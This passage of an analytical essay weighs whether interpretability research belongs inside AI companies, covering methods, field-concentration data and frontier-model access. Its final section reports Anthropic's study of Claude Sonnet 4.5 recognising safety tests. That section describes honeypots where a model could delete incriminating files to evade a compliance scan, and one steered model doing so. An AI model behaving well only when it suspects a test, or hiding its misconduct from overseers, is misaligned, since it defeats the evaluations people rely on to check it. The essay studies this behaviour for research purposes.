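# Interpretability research inside and outside AI companies since 2021: was housing it in the companies a sound bet?

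## What the bet was: interpretability teams in companies from 2021

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, often by studying the numbers inside it. Engineers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the network does its task well. Because they don't write the network line by line, they mostly cannot explain how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that uses those numbers to work out how the network computes its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a demanding test for understanding a network: someone who knows its mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else of practical use, such as control it more precisely.

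Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. A chatbot can write out its reasoning, but what it writes may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this mismatch among the problems its interpretability team hopes to catch.

Since 2021, many of the field's best-known results have come from teams inside Anthropic and the other companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. University groups, nonprofits and independent researchers have mostly studied smaller models or ones that anyone can download. Putting so much of the work inside companies was a choice, and some of the people who made it explained their reasons at the time, so we can ask whether they chose well.

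### What the researchers look at

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. In a plain kind of network, each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With two inputs that is

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

If a neuron's weights are 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, and inputs of 1 and 4 give 0. The network learns its weights in training, and they stay the same for every input, while the activations change. Chris Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from OpenAI, compared the researcher's position to reading code in which each variable (is_wheel, is_dog, is_car) is defined only by question marks. Researchers can make sense of a weight only if they already know what the two neurons it connects respond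 to.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. Among other tests, they rotated an image that activated one neuron, and its activation gradually fell while the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set weights by hand, following their own account of how the detector works, and the result was fairly close to the original. A curve is an example of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons or sometimes just one.

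A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights leading into a car neuron make it fire when windows appear at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Researchers can test whether they understand a circuit by predicting what will change when they edit its weights.

The same network also showed why this is hard. One layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called this spreading "superposition" and explained it geometrically. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones, so a network can store more features than it has neurons as long as those features rarely occur together. This makes the network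 harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

The sparse autoencoder, which spread through the field after 2023, is one answer to superposition. It is a second network that takes the activations x of the model under study, turns them into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

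f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

In a common version, training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises having many entries active at once, and λ sets the trade-off. Each entry has its own direction in the activations, and researchers hope that each direction matches one feature. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features this way from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One is active when a text in English, Russian or Japanese mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model receives a picture of the bridge. But the copy loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-entry autoencoder, the model did only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing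 power.

A probe is a simpler tool for researchers who already know what to look for. To find out whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the activations, and trains a small classifier on them to tell the two cases apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. Probes can also mislead. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's own representations.

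Steering comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations a, scaled by a strength α, and the model continues from a + αv. The researcher then observes how the output changes. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly for 24 hours by turning up the bridge feature, without telling the model to talk about bridges or training it further. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when users asked the altered model how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

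### Where the field lived in 2021

AI companies were doing interpretability research before Anthropic existed. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 until 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Saphra and Wiegreffe say he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" there to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer.

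Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic with several colleagues. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and at least nine others also came from OpenAI, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, which it promised to spend on large AI systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In an interview that summer, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the company had 17 people, no office yet, and a computing cluster that cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic was a for-profit company whose charter let it put its mission ahead of shareholder value. Its interpretability team switched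 from image models to language models, starting with small ones.

An academic field already existed outside the companies. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been publishing analyses of what happens inside language models since 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, whose founders included Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, and by 2020 the discipline's main conference had a track for interpretability. David Bau, now at Northeastern University, had developed ways to identify what single units in image networks detect. Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford worked on causal tests of what a model's internal parts do.

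The two communities did not get on especially well at first. Until mid-2023 the mechanistic researchers, many of whom had come to the subject through worries about AI risk, shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, so academics often missed them. When the mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, a standard mechanistic tool that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer. A popular guide to the field credited it to a 2022 paper, but two academic papers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, the mechanistic side replied that its detailed explanations went deeper. Either way, people who wanted to do this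 research in 2021 could have joined a university field with methods, students and a conference.

Interpretability research has since grown outside these two as well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities in Boston, Tel Aviv and Melbourne, nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and the startup Goodfire. MATS, a training programme that dates from 2021, has brought in many people with no background in machine learning. OpenAI later built new interpretability teams.

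### The argument for being inside

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of the reasoning. It says that a major reason for the company to exist is that safety research has to happen on frontier systems, and it gives several grounds for this. The most serious dangers may appear only in models near human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them will produce convincing evidence of it. A footnote adds that using a model through an interface is not enough for interpretability and some other kinds of research, which require developing the systems in-house.

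Within that programme, mechanistic interpretability was "a big, risky bet". Anthropic hoped that people who understood a network's algorithms could review them much as they would review code, and either find unsafe parts or give strong assurances that there were none. It was most concerned about a model that behaves well in every test because it is pretending to be safe. The company argued that behavioural tests could hardly distinguish such a model from a safe one, but that interpretability might.

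That document appeared two years after the decision, so the 2021 interview is better evidence of what the founders thought when they made it. In the interview, Olah argued that researchers fall behind when they work apart from the people training large models. He guessed that someone studying models built by others would work one to three years behind the frontier. A researcher at a company that trains large models, but who doesn't work closely with the people training them, might lag by six months to a year. Academic labs would lag the most, and he thought many of them had only a couple of GPUs (the chips that train and run these models). He attributed much of the lag to practical obstacles. Large models break ordinary software tools, every experiment is expensive, and the people who know how to handle the models are the ones who trained them. He said, for example, that without a state-of-the-art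 model it would have been impossible to discover the neurons in OpenAI's image model CLIP that respond to a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and his written name.

These are one founder's estimates, from an interview in which he was also recruiting. The CLIP example is a good one, but the curve detectors and the car circuit came from InceptionV1, which by 2020 was several years old and far behind the frontier. Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (roughly, weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Given those numbers, it was reasonable to think that the field had plenty left to do on small models before it needed large ones, but also to worry that methods that worked on small models would fail on large ones and that nobody would find out until late.

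The same interview also contains a good argument for the other side. When his host asked what researchers with small budgets could contribute, Olah answered that interpretability does not require everyone to train large models. A few organisations could train them once and many people could study them, if someone found a safe way to share them. He pointed to CERN and the Hubble telescope as examples of expensive science that no single laboratory could build and that whole fields have learned to share, an arrangement close to an independent institute.

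Anthropic also admitted that a company that studies frontier models by building them may speed up the race it worries about. Olah thought the acceleration would be marginal and the gain for safety research large. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, the writer and researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the document did not address the incentives of founders, funders and staff, all of whom would feel pressure to accelerate, or whether other companies would pay attention to any safety work Anthropic published.

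### Six premises

Taken together, the case for housing interpretability in companies needs six things to be true.

1. Researchers can answer some important questions only on frontier models. This is the central claim of *Core views on AI safety*. It covers interpretability only if large models contain something that matters for safety and that smaller ones lack.

2. Outsiders cannot get enough access to frontier models. The company's footnote asserts this, and the word "enough" carries most of the weight, because there are many degrees of access between typing questions into a chatbot and holding the weights.

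3. Companies supply engineering and money that other homes cannot. Dario Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that when his group began measuring how models improve with scale, a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, about the size of an academic grant. The group forecast that the trend would hold even for models that cost $10 billion.

4. Enough of the work gets out for others to check and reuse it. In 2021 Olah said that Anthropic planned to share its safety research with the world. The company also said in 2023 that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable, and some findings about how models work could fall under either heading.

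5. Company housing does not steer the field towards worse questions. Neither the interview nor *Core views on AI safety* argues for this, which is roughly Matuschak's complaint. A company may prefer problems that its own products have, or results that make those products look safe.

6. Company backing lasts. Here Anthropic gave no guarantee. It wrote that interpretability was "just our current direction" and that it would change course if other work looked more promising. *The Checklist*, a later plan from inside the company, says that the ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and it lists a shortage of computing power and a botched training run among the things that could go wrong. A safety team in that position shares the company's commercial risks.

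The premises support the bet in different ways. If outsiders can get full access to frontier models, nobody has to join a company to answer the questions that require them. Engineering and money could justify a company team even if smaller models were enough, since a well-equipped team gets further on any model. Publication, the choice of questions and lasting support determine how much of the benefit reaches anyone else. Each can partly fail, and a team that publishes half of what it learns may still be worth having.

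### A sound bet and a winning one

The decision in 2021 to house interpretability teams in AI companies was sound if a careful person, knowing what could be known then, would have expected more from it than from the alternatives. It succeeded if it produced more than they would have. A decision can be sound without succeeding, or succeed without being sound. For example, staking a pound on a fair coin at odds of three to one is a sound bet even if it loses, while the same stake at one to three is a poor bet even if it wins. Later discoveries count directly towards success, but they count towards soundness only where people in 2021 had reason to expect them.

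In 2021 it was already clear that training costs were rising steeply and that university labs were falling behind. Nobody yet knew whether circuit analysis would work on a large language model, or how good freely downloadable models would become. The founders' own history offered a little evidence about how long company backing lasts, since the head of OpenAI's interpretability team had just left, about two years after taking the job, to build another team elsewhere.

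Both judgements also need a fair comparison, which is the same people with the same money, either spread over universities or gathered in an independent institute. Comparing Anthropic's team with a professor who has two GPUs, roughly as Olah did in 2021, flatters the team. An independent institute could have studied downloadable models, trained medium-sized ones of its own, or bargained with companies for access to theirs. It might even have found backers, since Anthropic's first round came from Tallinn and other individual funders rather than venture capital firms. We can only guess whether they would have paid tens of millions of dollars a year for an institute with no products. An institute would have found it even harder to raise the much larger sums that Anthropic raised later, starting with its second round of $580 million.

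Whether the bet was sound may also depend on how many researchers made it. One team could join a company at little risk to the field, because universities and nonprofits would still ask other questions and check the team's results. The risk would be much greater if most of the field's best people and computing power moved to two or three companies, since a change of plan at one of them could set back the whole field.

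## How concentrated the field is, and how to measure it

The damage that a change of plan at one company could do to interpretability depends on how much of the field the companies hold. Calling the field concentrated could mean that a few organisations employ most of its researchers, write most of its papers, receive most of its citations, own most of its computing power, or decide who can study frontier models from the inside. A field can be concentrated in some of these ways but not others.

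### An invented field

Suppose a field consists of two companies and eight universities. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Each company | Each university | Whole field | Effective number of organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 18 | 8 | 100 | 8.6 |
| Papers a year | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Citations | 300 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 |
| GPUs | 480 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Frontier models it can study from the inside | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

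The last column is a standard measure of concentration. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the organisations' shares of the total, then

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Ten organisations with equal shares give N = 10, and one organisation with the entire share gives N = 1. For citations, each of the two companies has a share of 0.3 and each of the eight universities has 0.05. The squared shares add up to 2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.0025 = 0.2, so N = 1/0.2 = 5. The citations are as concentrated as they would be among five equal organisations.

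Measured by papers, this field is as dispersed as ten organisations can be, since each publishes 10 of the 100 papers a year. Eight of the organisations are universities and two are companies. If both companies gave up interpretability, the universities would still publish their 80 papers a year, but none would be about the inside of a frontier model.

Access also differs from the other four in that organisations can share it without using it up. Ten labs can study copies of the same model, whereas a GPU busy with one lab's experiment can't run another's. If one of the companies opened its model to all eight universities, access would spread immediately, but the company would keep control because it could withdraw that access.

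### Papers and citations

The most useful figures come from AI safety research as a whole, which includes much of interpretability. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from OpenAlex, an open research database, supplemented with work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used a keyword search followed by a language model to identify 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

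Most of the analysis divides credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the paper and half its citations.

| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers, not divided | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, divided by authorship | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, divided by authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
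| Citations of all generative AI papers, divided by authorship | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

The companies wrote about a third of the safety papers and fewer than a third of the generative AI papers, but received most of the citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

For generative AI, the formula above gives N = 7.6 for the eleven organisations' papers and N = 5.9 for their citations. Google DeepMind accounts for nearly all of the concentration in citations. It has 69,453, more than the top four universities combined, and without it N for the other ten organisations is 9.2, close to an even spread. In safety research the companies' advantage is broader, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. However, Strauss and colleagues point out that citations, which measure attention, do not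 measure originality. In many areas, universities work out the basic ideas that companies then refine and apply.

These figures are only a rough guide to interpretability. The study's "interpretability and transparency" category covers any method of explaining what a model does, including methods that don't examine its internals. Each paper gets just one label, which a language model chose from the title and abstract. A paper on detecting deception from a model's activations fits the interpretability category, but it also fits "alignment", whose definition mentions deception. Strauss and colleagues report no check of the labels against human readers, and they name the model that assigned them as o3-mini in one place and GPT-4o mini in another.

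Gaps in the data skew the comparison in both directions. The dataset lacks an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, whose roughly 13,000 citations would raise the companies' total by a tenth. But it also lacks nonprofits such as EleutherAI, and its six universities do not include Northeastern or the Technion, where Bau and Belinkov work. It counts research blog posts that Anthropic or OpenAI published on their websites, but generally not those by university groups or independent researchers, which matters because so much of the field's early work was published on blogs.

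The way papers are counted can change the answer even more than the gaps do. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a survey of about 58,700 papers on language processing, 27.65% of the papers had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% had industry authors alone. Someone could honestly call either number industry's share of the field, though the first is about ten times the second.

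One count separates out mechanistic interpretability, but it covers only companies. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 19 of them (24%) as mechanistic interpretability. Only research on improving human feedback had more, with 31. They suggest that the focus on interpretability may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives the companies share, since Anthropic produced "12 out of the 17" papers in the category, though elsewhere they give the total as 19.

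The figure also looks too low. In the comments under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post that shared the report, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the dataset missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts he considered comparable to the Anthropic updates in the dataset, and two more papers that would qualify under a looser definition. Oscar Delaney replied that the search had covered only papers that were linked from the companies' websites or had certain keywords in their titles. The Anthropic updates had qualified because Anthropic's website called them papers. Delaney decided not to add Conmy's items, because adding items for only one company would have been inconsistent.

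Anthropic's share depends heavily on which total is used. If the count of 12 Anthropic papers is right, they make up 71% of 17 papers or 63% of 19. Adding Conmy's three missing papers lowers the share to 55%, and adding everything on his list lowers it to 46%. Anthropic clearly produced a very large share of the three companies' work in the area, but we can't tell from these counts whether it produced most of it. Delaney and colleagues did not count university papers, so we also can't tell from their figures how much of mechanistic interpretability as a whole came from companies.

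These counts cover only published research. If companies hold back more of their research than universities do, the companies' share of the work is higher than their share of the papers.

### Researchers

There is even less data on how many people work in the field. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, the 80,000 Hours host guessed, without a count, that the field had grown in five years from "a handful of people" to "potentially hundreds". More than 600 people attended the field's own workshop in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the organisers' proposal for the next one. That suggests at least hundreds of people are interested in the field, though most of those who attended may not work on interpretability full time.

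Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop are the clearest measure of growth. The workshop has run three times, alongside ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences. Its programme chairs report 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026 (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*). The venue had room for only about 200 posters in 2026, but more papers than that met the standard, so the chairs accepted further papers as virtual posters.

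The 801 submissions, more than five times the 2024 count, also overstate the growth in research. The chairs had noticed that many abstracts made no sense even to specialists, so they ran every submission through a program that detects AI-written text. The share of heavily AI-written papers had grown, and those papers were much less likely to be accepted. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly invented references. Single-author papers, which tended to be more AI-written than average, rose from 9% of submissions to 24%, and one person was first author on six submissions.

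AI-written papers by lone authors can't explain all of the growth, because submissions with more than one author also rose, from about 130 to about 600. Some of those will be AI-written too, and the chairs do not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the growth of the field. But the detector flagged little text in over 90% of the papers the chairs picked as the best, so people are still doing careful work.

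These numbers don't include where the authors work, so they can't measure how concentrated the field is. A few company teams are unlikely to have written most of the 801 submissions, so a great many people outside those teams are probably now at least trying to do this research. But we can't estimate what share of researchers they make up, let alone what share of the most experienced ones. Five senior people at one company would be a tiny part of a headcount of hundreds, but losing them could still do the field a lot of harm.

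### Computing power

The evidence on computing power is much better. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. They then looked at the quarter that used the most computing power relative to other models of the same period. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers built around 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry labs built 16 on their own and academic institutions built one.

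They also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. On average, groups with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while others had much the same machines as a university lab.

The gap in model building has since widened. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. The 90% figure covers all notable models, whereas the earlier series covered only the largest quarter, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the direction is clear. In a survey from the same year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, not far from the couple of GPUs Olah mentioned in 2021 when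 describing academic labs, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

Public programmes have made up a little of the difference. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared US facility, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Anthropic's annual spending was already on that scale in 2021.

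Most of these figures are about building models, but interpretability researchers usually study models that someone else has already trained, which takes far less computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues found academics doing this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. If a company trains a model and gives it away, university groups can write papers about it for years, so a field's papers can be dispersed even when its computing power is concentrated. Delaney and colleagues thought that academia might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models.

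More computing power probably helps researchers get noticed, but how much it helps is less clear. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to reach the top venues. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, found that papers with industry authors used the most computing power, but concluded that more computing power did not ensure greater impact. Its data are patchy, since even at the end of the period studied only 49% of papers reported both the type and the number of GPUs used. Neither study is about interpretability, where a good idea tested on a small model may count for more than it does in work on building better models.

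### Access, and what the figures support

No comparable dataset covers access to frontier models, because access comes in many degrees and companies often arrange it privately. We hardly need one for models whose weights a company keeps to itself, since that company decides who else may see the internals. Strauss and colleagues note that the interfaces companies offer to outsiders often leave out the internals that matter for safety, and that academic partnerships tend to be tightly restricted and to require the company's approval before publication. Control over this kind of access is therefore about as concentrated as model development.

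On this evidence, interpretability is concentrated in computing power and in control over access to frontier models, and probably in citations as well, if it resembles the rest of safety research. Universities wrote nearly two-thirds of the safety papers even in a sample that left out many university groups and every nonprofit, so the figures do not support the claim that companies write most of the papers. Nobody has published a count of researchers good enough to show whether they are concentrated too.

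If Anthropic closed its interpretability team, the field would probably still produce most of its papers, but research on Claude's internals would stop unless Anthropic let someone else do it.

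## What can be learned only from a frontier model

The first of the six premises is that frontier models contain important things that researchers couldn't find in a model they can download. How much the field would lose if research on Claude's internals stopped depends on whether this is true of Claude. Researchers learned much of what they know about language models from small or open ones, which counts against the premise.

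### What researchers found without one

A language model combines blocks of neurons with attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Suppose a story introduces Harriet Vane, and some pages later the model reaches the word "Harriet" again. An induction head raises the chance that the next word is "Vane". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it. The induction head finds the word marked "Harriet", which is "Vane", and copies it.

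Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how induction heads formed during the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared early and within a short window, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers switched the heads off in small models, much of that ability disappeared. For the larger models, the evidence linking the heads to this ability was mostly the coincidence in timing. The team worked at Anthropic, but nothing in the study required a frontier model. Its largest model had less than a tenth as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020.

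In the same year, a university group that included David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov studied how models store facts (Meng et al., 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands and recorded the activations as it answered "Seattle". They ran the sentence again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which ruined the answer, then used activation patching to restore the original activations one place at a time. Restoring blocks of neurons in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, did most to bring "Seattle" back. By altering the weights in one such block, the group could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit. The method also worked on GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Anyone can download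 both models.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) corrected part of that account in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They found that the layers where the tracing located a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit. They used GPT-J, so the correction didn't require a bigger model either.

By 2026 outsiders could study much larger models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the startup Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token (a word or part of one) passes through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on single neurons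 and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also activate the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

These results contradict the older view of neurons, which had made sparse autoencoders seem necessary. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in another open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function. The estimate appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that accompanies the Goodfire study, and counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In* and now thinks its interpretation of the car feature that seemed to spread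 over dog neurons was wrong, because no later neuron uses that combination.

Cammarata also names two 2023 studies that made language models look hopelessly tangled. In Anthropic's single-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable at best in GPT-2 XL. Both companies had far larger models at the time. The 90% estimate is preliminary and depends on how strictly one defines a job. If it is roughly right, small models did mislead researchers, who corrected the error with better tools and larger models that anyone can download.

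Researchers with company ties use such models too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took up a task that Anthropic had studied in Claude, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. It found small groups of neurons that represent the middle step, the state, and showed that steering them could change the answer.

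### A model that recognised its tests

The best evidence for the premise comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025. Evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations found that it often recognised when they were testing it (Fortune, 2025). This makes some safety tests unreliable. In a honeypot, for example, the model plays a company's AI assistant and reads emails that give it a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. The emails might reveal that a compliance scan is about to uncover its misconduct, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

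The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the bad action in about 11% of these honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took it in none of 100, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score could therefore reflect either good values or mere awareness of the test, a problem Anthropic had feared in 2023.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report published with the model, describes how researchers tried to tell the two apart. They first compared the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in its post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then used a sparse autoencoder to rank the features whose activity had grown most on each set of misalignment tests, which check whether the model will act harmfully or against its developers' intentions. Several features near the top related to fakery, including one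 that responds to false or suspicious content and one that responds to machine-generated text. Another responds to discussions of AI safety. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

Next they exaggerated the difference between models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and chooses the next token according to these scores. The researchers combined the logits of two models:

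amplified = new + α(new − old)

The method exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one by an amount set by α. At α = 0 the result is the new model unchanged, and at α = 1 the difference is doubled. When Sonnet 4.5 was amplified against Sonnet 4, it said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answers. Goodfire had published this method earlier in 2025.

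So the model represented something like "this is fake", and did so more strongly as training went on. To find out whether that affected its conduct, the researchers had to intervene. They collected fourteen directions in the activations, ten of them from autoencoder features and four from pairs of short prompts. One prompt in a pair described an AI undergoing a test, for example, and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the activations at the end of the second from those at the end of the first gives a direction:

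v = a(test) − a(conversation)

They then steered against it at every token, subtracting v instead of adding it.

On the honeypots, steering against any of the fourteen directions made the model remark on tests less often. The most effective directions also made it take bad actions in 8–9% of honeypots, while most did so in 1–5% or in none. In one case the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. Steering with ten random features, as a control, reduced the remarks by less and produced no bad actions.

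The effect was weaker on two other sets of tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarks on the test | Bad actions, unsteered | Bad actions, most effective steering | Bad actions, Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

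The study has become known for the rise from 0% to 8%. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks by the time it wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass, and reports that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of about 8%.

Anthropic's evidence supports a weaker claim. The 8–9% figure comes from a sample of 100 responses and is the highest of fourteen results, so it will tend to overstate the typical effect. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to make its effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent.

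Steering may have impaired the model as well as changing how it understood the situation. The model deleted the files without the reasoning out loud that usually accompanies bad behaviour on these tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have degraded its thinking. The random features are a good check on this for the autoencoder directions, because the researchers gave both the same strength. They are a weaker check on the directions from pairs of prompts, whose strengths varied, including the one Google DeepMind credits with the best result.

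A direction could also combine ethics with awareness of tests, so that steering against it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since the prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. Even if the directions represent only awareness of tests, the model was not necessarily scheming. Recognising a test might just make it more likely to act on its principles.

Without steering, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted bad actions only slightly better than chance in 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot. Still, the random control makes it hard to attribute the whole effect of steering to damage, and a similar effect appeared in longer simulated conversations. Sonnet 4.5 probably behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but on the honeypots even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor.

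Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers could not have studied this behaviour empirically a year earlier, because the models were not good enough. Outside the companies, Hua and collaborators on the MATS training programme got round part of this problem by training models to act differently when they detect an evaluation, then trying to steer them out of it. Google DeepMind cites the work as an example of studying evaluation awareness in open models. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, they know how the model should act if the steering works. Anthropic could not know this about Sonnet 4.5, so a trained open model is the better place to test the method. But Anthropic could not have learned from such a model whether Sonnet 4.5's own perfect score was real.

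### Training records and real incidents

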